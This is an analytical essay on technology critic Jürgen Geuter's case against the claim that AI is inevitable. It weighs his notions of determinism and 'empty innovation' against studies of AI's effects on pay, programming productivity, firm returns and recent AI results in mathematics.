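# Jürgen Geuter's case against the claim that AI is inevitable

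## Who Jürgen Geuter is and what technological determinism means

Jürgen Geuter is a German computer scientist and technology critic who writes and speaks under the name tante, German for "aunt". Much of Geuter's recent work concerns generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code from patterns learned in large bodies of data. In it, Geuter argues against the claim that AI is inevitable, meaning that it will advance or be adopted whatever people decide, and that they can only adapt. That claim draws on technological determinism, the older idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

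### From blockchain to AI

Geuter has a diploma in computer science with a minor in philosophy and has left academia, according to the Elevate festival's biography, *Jürgen Geuter / tante* (2024). Geuter works as research director at ART+COM Studios in Berlin, which designs for clients from industry, culture and research. Geuter (2026) described the work as taking new and old technologies and seeing whether one can do something interesting with them, in *Die Ludditen hatten recht* ("The Luddites were right"), the notes to a talk in Bremen.

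Before AI, Geuter was known for criticising blockchain and the metaverse. A blockchain is a shared database whose users can add entries but not delete them. "Web3" was the plan to rebuild much of the internet on such databases, with tradable tokens for everything. The metaverse was meant to be a lasting virtual world that people would enter through a headset. Geuter advises political parties and the Bundestag, the German parliament, and has appeared there as an expert on both subjects. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2018), the list of experts for a hearing on blockchain, lists Geuter as an author and blogger. In 2022, the committee for digital affairs invited Geuter back for a hearing on Web3 and the metaverse.

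The transcript of that second hearing, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 24. Sitzung* (2022), already contains most of the argument that Geuter later applied to AI. Geuter said that blockchain was 14 years old, yet its supporters still presented it as a young technology that needed more time. In 2018 they had promised that it would transform supply chains and digital identity, and it had transformed neither. Asked why such projects still received public money, Geuter cited the fear of missing out, the worry that if we do not do this, others will. Geuter also mocked appeals to what the technology might one day become, offering to accept several million in funding on the grounds that Geuter's cooking would at some point save the world.

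Some people in the room drew a different lesson. Ludwig Siegele of *The Economist* shared most of the criticism of crypto but recalled that, early in Siegele's career, people had said the internet would never work properly. Ronja Kemmer, a Christian Democrat member, compared the debate with the one about AI some five years earlier. Kemmer said that people now met AI in everyday life, and that the same would surely happen with the technologies under discussion. This argument for inevitability by analogy is weak, but so is the opposite one, because the metaverse staying empty tells us little about whether AI will go unused. Geuter's record on Web3 justifies considering the argument about AI, but it doesn't justify accepting it.

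Geuter has made that argument in an article, two talks and an interview. The fullest version is the article, *KI* (Geuter, 2024), published in the journal PROKLA in December 2024. It develops the idea of "empty innovation", a novelty that organisations introduce because it counts as innovative, without measurable improvement to the problem it is meant to solve. *Glaubt nicht alles, was ihr glaubt* ("Don't believe everything you believe"; tante, 2025), a talk given in Vienna in January 2025, discusses older promises of the digital world such as openness and decentralisation. Its slides consist of short phrases. The Bremen talk, a year later, deals with AI at work, and its slides include speaker's notes. The most recent text is *KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit* ("In the end AI means more work"; Geuter, 2026), an interview in the business magazine Surplus from September 2026. Readers without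 an account can see only the opening.

PROKLA's byline describes Geuter as a computer scientist, author and Luddite. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and in ordinary speech the name is an insult for people who are afraid of technology. Geuter uses it for people who judge a technology by whom it serves. The insult would also fit poorly with Geuter's job at ART+COM, which has built its own virtual reality hardware for more than twenty years, as Geuter told the Bundestag.

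### Determinism and the claim of inevitability

The researcher danah boyd, who founded the institute Data & Society, describes determinism in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024) as the notion of "if x, then y", meaning that if we do one thing, a particular outcome is inevitable. This definition covers both hopes and fears, so saying that social media will connect the world is as deterministic as saying that it will destroy democracy.

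In Bremen, Geuter introduced the idea differently, with a passage from the historian David Noble's book *Progress Without People*. Noble described technological determinism as the domination of the present by the past, which Geuter explained as the belief that the present is as it is because of the technologies people have developed. Noble described technological progress as the domination of the present by the future, which Geuter explained as the belief that people must do everything today to make some technical vision come true. Noble thought the two ideas together had destroyed people's view of the technology they actually live with.

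Noble's use of "determinism" is narrower than the usual one, which also covers the future. The passage still helps to place the claim of inevitability, which is mostly about the future. Geuter's example in the Bremen notes is the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across most kinds of mental work, for 2026 or perhaps 2027. Geuter doubts the forecast. The notes also record the demand that came with it, that people should now prepare.

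Someone can claim that AI is inevitable without being a determinist. A company director may have no view about the inner logic of technology but still expect every competitor to buy AI, and so feel obliged to buy it too. This is the fear of missing out that Geuter described to the Bundestag. It differs from determinism because the pressure comes from other people's decisions, which an agreement or a law could in principle change. Neither would help if technology followed a logic of its own.

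### Three meanings of "inevitable"

"AI is inevitable" can mean three separate things: that someone will build the technology, that organisations everywhere will use it, or that it will change society in a fixed way, regardless of who uses it and under what rules.

Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that it must buy a chatbot to answer patients' questions because AI is coming anyway. The supplier is right to the extent that the chatbot has already been invented. The supplier can demonstrate it that afternoon, and no vote by the hospital's board will make it disappear.

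A hospital doesn't adopt a chatbot until somebody signs the contract, and its board can refuse. The board can also wait a year for results from other hospitals, or use the chatbot to book appointments and keep nurses on the telephone for questions about symptoms. It has these choices even if most hospitals in the country buy a chatbot.

Buying the software does not determine its effects either. One hospital may use the time saved to let reception staff help patients who cannot manage the website, while another with the same software may cut those jobs and leave patients with answers that nobody checks. The difference lies in the staffing plan and in who is responsible for mistakes.

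The example resembles a real German debate, described by Geuter in PROKLA, about using AI to keep the care system running despite a shortage of staff. Geuter writes that ministries and care providers put large sums into AI experiments because they consider AI *alternativlos*, without alternative, if the system is to survive. He replies that the shortage comes mainly from poor working conditions, which people can change, and that a chatbot cannot feed or wash a resident. The claim that AI is without alternative is about adoption, and the chatbot's existence does not support it.

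Virtual reality shows that a technology can work and find buyers without being generally adopted. Geuter told the Bundestag that it has been just about to arrive for thirty years, but the general public has never taken it up. It has stayed in niches where it is very useful. Architects and designers, for example, use it to walk through a building before construction starts.

Following a standard German business dictionary, Geuter distinguishes an invention, the new thing itself, from an innovation, the wider change that goes with it. In the PROKLA article's example, the assembly line was the invention, and the innovation was the change in how people organised work and in who held power over it.

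The three claims are partly connected. A cheap and useful product is likely to spread, and if health insurers began to pay only hospitals with a chatbot, the board would have very little choice. Some effects also follow from the design. For example, a chatbot that runs only on the supplier's servers makes every hospital that buys it depend on that supplier. The claim about invention is an observation when it concerns a product already on the market but a forecast when it concerns AGI, so one can accept it for the product and still doubt it for AGI.

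### From "whether" to "how fast"

The claim of inevitability matters politically because it changes what people discuss. A hospital board that accepts it will talk about the budget and start date for a chatbot without ever having decided whether the hospital needs one. Anyone who later questions the need looks like an obstacle, and if the project fails, those in charge can say they had no choice.

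The written questions for the 2022 hearing contain a good example of technological determinism. Committee members asked whether Germany risked losing touch with the world's leaders in technology and business by giving the metaverse too little priority. They assumed that there is a race and that Germany should be in it. Geuter (2022), in *Fragenkatalog Öffentliche Anhörung „Web 3.0 und Metaverse“*, rejected that premise and pointed to a metaverse party the European Union had just held, which cost about €400,000 and drew between five and ten guests at its busiest. He answered that it was good that most German companies were holding back.

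The pressure to adopt AI is broader than it was for the metaverse. In its introduction to the Geuter interview, Surplus describes German executives who feel they must act because a company that does not invest is soon considered left behind. It also notes that AI has long been part of working life. In 2022, people could answer the pressure to adopt the metaverse by pointing out that hardly anyone used it, but anyone who wants to reopen the question of whether to use AI has to argue about a technology that many people already use.

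Asking only "how fast" would be reasonable if general adoption were certain, because a long debate about whether to adopt would then waste time that a hospital could spend on training its staff. But people who say adoption is certain very often point to how well the technology works, which is evidence about invention rather than adoption.

### Critics can be determinists too

Critics of technology, boyd argues, often fall into the same deterministic trap as its promoters. They have their own incentives to do so, boyd adds, since dire predictions appeal to funders and make for fantastic opinion pieces. In *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025), an interview held in Edinburgh later that year, boyd said that many peers, and even dear friends, had taken up as much of a "deterministic and inevitability logic" as boyd had seen in the technology industry over decades. boyd also said that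 academics were being drawn into the story of AI's inevitability, and wanted them to do more than react to it.

Geuter is open to the charge of technological determinism in places. In the notes for his Bremen talk, he writes that AI creates black boxes in work processes, a massive decay of skills and a massive dependence on the companies that supply it. He attaches no other conditions, so these claims have the form "if x, then y". Elsewhere in the talk he blames employers, who he says use the story that AI can do everything to weaken their employees, and he writes on a slide near the end that bosses, not robots, are taking people's jobs. The second argument is better, because if AI by its nature took away workers' skills, there would be nothing to negotiate about except a ban.

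Instead, boyd proposes thinking in probabilities. Some futures are more likely than others, and a new technology shifts the odds. A bridge between two large cities changes far more than a bridge to nowhere. Chemotherapy improves some patients' prospects, but a responsible doctor promises nothing and adjusts the treatment as results come in. At the hospital, buying the chatbot may make job cuts more likely, and an agreement with the staff may make them less likely again.

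This way of thinking helps Geuter counter suppliers' claim that AI is inevitable, but it also somewhat limits his case. A development can be very probable without being inevitable, and a sensible board prepares for what is very probable. Refuting the claim of inevitability therefore does not show that AI will stay in a niche, or that it should.

### Looking at what is

Geuter sets aside promises about the future and starts with technology as it exists now. This approach was the subject of "Looking At What Is", a June 2025 session for Tactical Tech, a non-profit organisation that studies technology's effects on society. The session was part of a programme for investigative journalists. According to the session page, Tactical Tech's *Jürgen Geuter* (2025), people usually discuss technology in terms of opportunities and risks, and assume that technical innovation, perhaps with some regulation,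 is the main path to a better future. The session aimed to refocus these discussions on a system's "actual properties and real-world impacts", using recent technological hypes as examples.

The PROKLA article shows this approach in practice. Geuter first separates the technical object, large statistical systems that extract patterns from data and reproduce them, from the AI of public debate, to which people ascribe nearly human powers of thought. He then asks what has changed for the people who use these systems. He counts some uses as real innovations, namely machine translation, recognising objects in images and support with certain steps of medical diagnosis. For the hospital, the same procedure would mean testing the chatbot on questions that its own patients have asked, finding out who corrects the wrong answers and how long that takes, and asking what happened to the staff in hospitals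 that already have one.

An obvious objection to Geuter's method is that a technology's present state is a poor guide when the technology is improving. Geuter conceded part of this to the Bundestag in 2022, saying that one can sometimes see potential and that it is legitimate to fund a last step that makes an invention usable. But Geuter rejected potential as a permanent excuse, still offered after 14 years. The method is sound on those terms, but its conclusions hold only as long as the system stays the same. The PROKLA article likens text generators to a smartphone keyboard that suggests the next likely word. That judgement was about the systems of 2024, so anyone who follows Geuter's method has to examine those of 2026 afresh.

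## How the claim that AI is inevitable works

The PROKLA article and the Bremen talk describe much the same sequence behind the claim of inevitability, though Geuter never sets it out as a numbered argument. Someone presents a future ability of AI as certain. Managers and ministers judge today's decisions by that future, and they buy AI because buying it counts as innovation. Known remedies have to wait, and anyone who declines to take part seems backward. Nobody has to show that the technology solves the problem at hand.

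### A forecast with instructions attached

Geuter illustrates the first step with the AGI forecast by Anthropic's CEO. In the Bremen notes, he adds that the predicted date changed from interview to interview and was sometimes 2025. He cares more about what the word AGI implies beyond naming a technology, which is that one magical machine will solve practically every problem and everyone else only has to get ready.

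Even if AI could do most kinds of mental work within a year, people would still have to decide which work to hand over. Geuter's objection to treating a forecast as an instruction therefore holds even if the forecast comes true. His talk makes this somewhat hard to see, because he moves straight on to evidence that the systems disappoint.

The company leaders have since changed part of their message. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Calling on companies to slow down assumes that they control the pace, so the leaders have conceded that the pace is a choice.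 They have conceded less about the direction, because agreeing to a slower pace still only addresses how fast AI should develop. The agreement will also be harder to put into practice than it was to reach, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out.

### Noble on the missing present

The passage Geuter showed in Bremen helps explain why people accept such instructions. It comes from the opening chapter of Noble's *Progress Without People*, a collection of what the Society for the History of Technology calls activist journalism and congressional testimony. Noble (1995) recalls in the preface that the chapter first appeared in a journal in 1983. He was trying to explain why unions resisted automation so little.

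Noble thought two habits of mind worked together. One is the "blind weight of the past", in which people assume the machines they have are the only ones they could have had, because they no longer see the decisions that led to them. The other is the "perpetual promise of the future", in which people excuse what a machine does to them now because they expect machines to benefit everyone one day.

Suppose an office brings in a text generator that creates extra work for a clerk. When she complains, one colleague tells her that offices have always had to adopt new machines, and another says the next version will fix the problem. Neither answers her complaint about the machine the office has now. She has lost what Noble calls "the present as the realm for assessments, decisions, and actions".

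Geuter's slides leave out Noble's account of where the confusion came from. Noble blamed union officials, left-wing politicians and intellectuals who had presumed to speak for the people working at the machines. The workers knew from daily experience what the equipment did, and without them the debate became abstract. This suggests that the people who use a technology should have a say in judging it. Noble also thought that a compelling vision of the future was essential in politics, but that it was worth little to people who could not defend themselves in the meantime.

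### Empty innovation

One of Geuter's slides from Vienna has the line, in English, "innovation is how we operationalize progress". Progress is too vague to put in a budget, but an innovation project has a start date and a price. In PROKLA, Geuter mocks the result as "I innovate, therefore I am". Companies point to the new technology they have introduced, and politicians also say they want to write "innovative regulation".

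The article distinguishes an invention from the wider change that makes it an innovation, so this self-description is hard to justify. By that standard, an organisation that buys something can tell whether it has innovated only by looking later at what changed.

Geuter starts with a mild form of empty innovation, which the business writer Steve Blank calls innovation theatre. Organisations hold hackathons and sticky-note workshops from which nobody expects a result, and at worst the staff lose an afternoon. Full empty innovation wastes more because the organisation actually installs the new thing. Many organisations introduce the same fashionable invention at almost the same time, on the circular reasoning that a new process must be introduced because it is new.

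Geuter gives two precedents. A few years ago, organisations everywhere were supposed to run their internal processes on blockchains and crypto tokens. Before that, everyone wanted to be "agile", and even public authorities suddenly wanted Scrum, a method software teams use to manage their own work. The second example fits less neatly, because Scrum suits the software teams it was made for, though an authority that adopts it for other work may gain nothing. Whether an innovation is empty therefore depends on how well the tool fits the problem.

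This also explains Geuter's concession that some AI has been a real innovation. He credits the transformer, a design for AI models that Google researchers published in 2017, with very good machine translation, which browsers now offer for almost any page. He says image recognition lets people search their own pictures more easily. But he doubts that professional translators find all this equally enriching. The doubt is fair, and it shows that "empty" and "harmful" are separate charges, since machine translation solves its intended problem but may still ruin a translator's income.

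Geuter introduced the term "empty innovation" at the re:publica conference in May 2024. In the abstract of *Empty Innovation* (tante, 2024), he raised a possible defence of the earlier hypes, which is that a few billionaires lost millions and the public got some great software libraries. One answer, in the PROKLA article, is that empty innovation ties up money and staff that could have gone into known solutions, so what a hype leaves behind has to be worth more than those solutions.

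Geuter's test for an empty innovation, "no measurable improvement", needs a date by which the improvement should have appeared. He told the Bremen audience himself that power looms took very long to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to rebuild every process around them. Someone who applied his test in 1810 might well have called the power loom an empty innovation, decades before it took over the industry. Geuter could reply that the owners' gains came with pollution, lower wages and worse cloth, as he says in the same talk, but that argument is about who benefited and would still leave the test without a date.

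### Betting the climate on AI

Geuter's clearest example of a postponed remedy is a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In October 2024, Schmidt spoke at the conference of a think tank that he funds, according to the technology blog Disconnect. When he was asked whether AI's demand for energy was compatible with climate targets, Schmidt said that the world would miss the targets anyway because it was "not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", Business Insider reported.

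Geuter paraphrases this as a bet that AI will eventually solve all problems, but Schmidt was speaking of only one. He argued by comparing two outcomes, missing the targets without AI and missing them by more but having AI to help. If the targets will be missed either way, the second outcome may well be better.

The argument depends on that "if". Geuter answers that people have known for decades that they need to rebuild the energy system and use less energy. "Not organized to do it" describes a political situation, which people can change. Schmidt treats politics as fixed and technology as almost unlimited, and anyone who starts from those assumptions will always find it sensible to wait. Geuter calls AI in this role a "meta-innovation", a future innovation that is supposed to bring the others and that lets people avoid acting today. Waiting does harm even if AI eventually brings those innovations,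 because the emissions from the intervening years stay in the atmosphere.

Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, adds a reason to doubt that the bet will pay off. Many people expect AI to help the climate by finding patterns in data, but Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that a lack of information seldom holds climate policy back. Better satellite analysis can show deforestation in more detail without stopping it. Rehak calls this an action gap. Efficiency gains can also encourage growth that cancels them out. If AI cuts the cost of cooling a data centre, companies may find it profitable to build more of them.

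Schmidt's side can reply that AI might help engineers design cheaper batteries or power stations, and that cheap clean energy makes political agreement easier. Geuter accepts that new technology such as electric cars can play a supporting role, so he cannot dismiss this possibility. The hope for better batteries is a reason to do AI research, but a government can pay for that research and rebuild the grid in the same year, so that hope is no reason to delay work on the grid.

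As Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. By July 2025, he was calling electricity the biggest challenge on the way to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability (Fortune, 2025), so the hoped-for solution to the energy problem had become a reason to need more energy. Geuter, however, overstates some of the evidence. He writes that in May 2024 Microsoft gave up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral by 2030, but according to the headline of the Bloomberg article he cites, the company's AI push only "imperils" its climate goal.

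### Care work without an alternative

In German care homes, the word *alternativlos* ("without alternative") is used to justify AI, as Schmidt's forecast is for the climate. Geuter finds it absurd that ministries and care providers respond to the care system's shortage of money by spending a lot of it on experiments that will hardly fill the gap.

A care home might lose nurses because the shifts are unbearable. Its manager can get a grant for an AI project more easily than money for two extra nurses, so the manager starts the project. The shifts stay as they are, and more nurses leave. A year later the shortage is worse, and AI seems even more necessary. The manager has made the claim that there is no alternative a little truer by acting on it, although nobody has lied or acted stupidly.

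Geuter says it is well known that poor working conditions are the main cause of the nursing shortage, but he cites no source. An ageing population would need more nurses even if conditions were excellent. He also considers only whether AI can feed and wash residents. Nurses spend part of their shifts on records, and software that shortened this work would improve the conditions he wants to improve. A nursing home could test this in a trial if it measured nurses' hours and was willing to stop using the software, but it would not be willing to stop if it considered AI *alternativlos* (without alternative).

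In the Surplus interview, Geuter says people know what they could do about the climate crisis and how they could organise health care better, but these remedies are not adopted because many people dislike them. Better working shifts, for example, cost money that somebody has to pay. AI seems to offer a way to avoid this dispute. Rehak shows why it cannot, at least where people disagree about the goal. Before anyone can use AI to make a care system "better", somebody has to define "better", which is what people disagree about.

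### How refusal comes to look backward

Geuter showed the Bremen audience teaching material for schoolchildren that described the Luddites as wanting to stop progress. His next slide read, "Progress for whom?" Describing the Luddites this way presents refusal as a character flaw, so nobody needs to hear the reasons for it.

In his introduction, Noble writes that people decry resistance to new technology as "irrelevant, futile, old-fashioned". He quotes a newspaper supplement in which Canadian telecommunications companies advertised the "information highway" and warned that companies that did not act would be left behind. German executives feel the same pressure about AI today. The comparison does not entirely favour the critics, since the internet did spread nearly everywhere. But the companies were also asking for taxpayers' support, and knowing that a network is coming does not determine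 how large a subsidy it should get.

L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and moral life, has collected rhetoric that presents technology as inevitable since 2012. He calls it the "Borg Complex", after the aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. One symptom is using "Luddite" as a casual slur. In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, published in The Convivial Society, Sacasas observes that people who say they are certain AI will prevail still use their wealth and power to make sure of it. Ohio State University has made using AI mandatory and Purdue University is making "AI competency" a condition of graduation, though neither rule would be needed if everyone were going to use AI anyway.

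Sacasas draws a moral lesson from this. He quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability a "powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because those who believe in it feel no responsibility. Sacasas asks them to have courage. Rehak compares a dozen common stories about AI with how the systems work and who runs them. He coins the term "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling anything digital AI, and he observes that treating AI as a force of nature benefits those who sell it.

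Geuter agrees with most of this. He adds an account of ordinary organisations, where decent people with a real problem and a limited budget choose something new over something that would help. Courage and a better understanding of the technology would not be enough to change that, because the manager of the care home also needs a grant that pays for nurses.

### "Already written"

Most of the people Geuter criticises take it for granted that AI is inevitable, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for it in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and say that any barriers people put up only delay the water.

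Their argument begins with physical constraints. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody could build a telescope before people could grind lenses. Once the conditions are in place, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies without any contact also developed similar techniques. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, currency and cities built on a grid.

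Barnett and colleagues also argue from economic incentives. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, so they conclude that systems that replace workers will beat tools that assist them. They also address technologies that countries have held back. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Nobody has cloned a human being, but they argue that cloning would take decades to bring any advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence that people can hold back a useful technology.

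All this is good evidence that if something can be built, someone will build it. If one laboratory refuses, another will probably go ahead. It is weaker evidence that AGI will be built, because a list of things discovered twice omits everything people tried to build and couldn't.

The evidence is much weaker for adoption. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Potters in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but people there had no carts until the Spanish came, probably because they had no animals to pull them. In Geuter's terms, they had the invention for centuries without the innovation. The argument that adoption is inevitable therefore has to rest on incentives, above all competitive pressure, and incentives depend partly on laws and prices that people set.

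The three authors hardly try to show that technology has fixed effects on society, and they concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. They say that full automation will be good for people, but Keller, a self-described "technodeterminist", objects in *Water Above the Ocean* that they give this claim a paragraph and a half and no evidence.

Part of the argument can help Geuter's case. If people can easily restrain a technology that has good substitutes, then they can refuse AI in his two examples, since better shifts could replace the care chatbot and a rebuilt energy system could replace waiting for AI to rescue the climate. Noble offers another reply. Barnett and colleagues count a delay as a defeat because the technology arrives in the end, but Noble thought the Luddites had some success when measured against a human lifetime, and twenty more years in a trade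 matter a great deal to the person who works in it.

Other critics dispute the word "written". In *The Jargon of Inevitability*, Kaeser (2026) argues that the conclusion of such arguments is necessary only within the model. It follows if the assumptions hold, but they may not hold in the world. One assumption is that humanity will stay as poor at acting together as it is now. Jan Kulveit disputes this in a short post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the trend is towards more coordination. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) thinks that people can at least influence which technologies come first. The labs' agreement of September 2026 is slight evidence for both views, since it shows that fierce rivals can agree on something, though so far only in words.

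Geuter's analysis is weakest where AI works and has no cheap substitute. Empty innovation means purchases that bring no measurable benefit, so the term does not cover a company that replaces half its staff with software that does the job well. The incentives that Barnett and colleagues describe would be strongest in that case, and Geuter would have to argue against the company on the basis of power and who shares in the gains. How common such companies are is a question of fact, and most of the studies Geuter cites on it date from 2023 to 2025.

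## Whether the evidence on AI's usefulness supports Geuter

Geuter told the Bremen audience that ChatGPT had been on the market for about three years, so substantial benefits should be visible by now. He cited studies of wages, programming and company returns to argue that there was little benefit. The studies cover models from 2023 to 2025, and some measure narrower things than he suggests.

### Pay and working hours in Denmark

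*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), is based on a survey answered by about 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. Geuter's notes call these 25,000 jobs and 7,000 organisations, but one organisation can have many workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard chose eleven occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay since ChatGPT appeared between chatbot users and similar people who did not use chatbots. As of June 2024 they found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

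The 1% limit holds only for the average, although the sentence Geuter quotes from the abstract reads as if it held in every occupation. For single occupations, the data generally rule out only changes of more than 6%, so journalists, for example, could have lost several per cent of their pay without the study detecting it.

Pay is also a poor measure of whether a tool is useful. Chatbot users in the survey reported saving 2.8% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. The result is therefore equally consistent with a chatbot that does nothing and a modestly useful one whose benefits go to someone other than the user. Geuter, who asks whom a technology serves, could have made more of the second possibility.

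The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), follows the same workers to December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard still found no effect on pay or hours, this time ruling out anything above 2%, even for people who used chatbots every day. But where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and when they did, their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. Some of them may have been people who would have changed occupation anyway.

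Geuter and the economists Humlum and Vestergaard all quote Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Geuter thinks this is still true. Humlum and Vestergaard think it describes an early phase, in which firms pay for training and reorganisation before they gain anything. Two years of data is too little to show which reading is right. American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, and many economists credit information technology with much of the rise, which counts somewhat against Geuter.

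### Programmers with and without AI

The trial of programmers is the most carefully designed of the studies Geuter cites. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

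Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by almost 40%.

Geuter reports this correctly, including that the developers felt more productive while they were slower. But the study covered only 16 people, and the plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. These developers knew their own code very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and more than half had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not show that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would fail in the same setting.

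Later models seem to have done better. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, those ten now needed about 18% less time and the newcomers about 4% less, but neither result is statistically significant. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did held back certain tasks. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore probably missed the cases where AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it cannot tell how much more.

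Asking people does not solve the problem. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers last spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. The gap between those developers' estimates and their measured speed is the trial finding that has held up best, and it is a good reason to distrust enthusiastic testimonials.

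The slowdown result is now out of date. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it doesn't measure how either group compares with people working without it. But if changing the model makes this much difference, a trial from early 2025 doesn't establish how AI affects programming today. Geuter gave his talk in January 2026, a month before METR published the follow-up.

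### What companies get for their money

The best-known figure in the talk, from a 2025 MIT report, is that 95% of the firms studied saw no return on AI. Geuter adds that the successful 5% were mostly sending mass e-mails. The report is based on interviews, a survey of managers and public descriptions of AI projects, which are weak support for such an exact figure. Many of the projects were also recent, and a trial project that has earned nothing after some months may still earn something later, a point that Geuter's own history of the power loom supports.

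Chen and Stratton (2026) offer much better evidence in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, and it partly supports Geuter. They followed software work at more than 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms introduced coding agents, programs that carry out longer tasks partly on their own, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of code for review. The amount of finished work rose only slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase larger than 12%.

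The extra code was held up in review. Colleagues have to check new code before it goes into use, and these checks took longer after the agents were introduced, with more comments and more code sent back for changes. Geuter had written in PROKLA that producing text and code faster makes their quality uncertain, which is fairly close to what happened. But this doesn't prove that the innovation is empty. The data are compatible with a 10% increase in finished software, and many firms would happily pay for that. Firms may also find better ways to review code.

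Geuter's remaining evidence on quality is older. In PROKLA he cites a figure of up to 41% more bugs when developers use AI, and a trial by Australia's financial regulator in which checking and correcting AI summaries took longer than writing them. In Bremen he added a *Columbia Journalism Review* test in which AI models wrote acceptable short summaries but poor long ones. He also described a since-withdrawn paper by an MIT doctoral student, which claimed that AI had helped a laboratory discover 44% more new materials. MIT no longer trusted the data. The withdrawal leaves less evidence that AI can help make discoveries, but doesn't show that it can't.

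### What the models of late 2026 can do

At the end of the PROKLA article, Geuter asks how anyone is supposed to find new solutions in the data of the past. AI models trained on such data have since found new solutions in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An analysis by djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

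No model could have copied the proof of the conjecture from its training data, because nobody had proved it. Old data can contain the methods for solving a problem without containing the solution, and human mathematicians also work from what they have read. Geuter is therefore wrong to suggest that AI trained on the past cannot produce anything new. Language models still produce text piece by piece, like the smartphone keyboard he compares them to, but this turned out to be a poor guide to what they can do, and he was wrong to conclude that they do so without regard to logical connections.

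In Bremen, Geuter also called the systems completely unsuitable for research. He was thinking of journalists looking for sources, and his claim no longer holds as a general statement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes how far coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they remain uneven. OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI acknowledged that some of this increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

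The same figures do not refute another of Geuter's complaints. He asked in PROKLA whose problem a machine solves if it sometimes lies and you never know when. If agents finish 46% of the tasks, somebody has to check which ones they finished. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the company withdrew three mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. A program can check a proof written in Lean, but no such program exists for a care plan or a letter to a patient.

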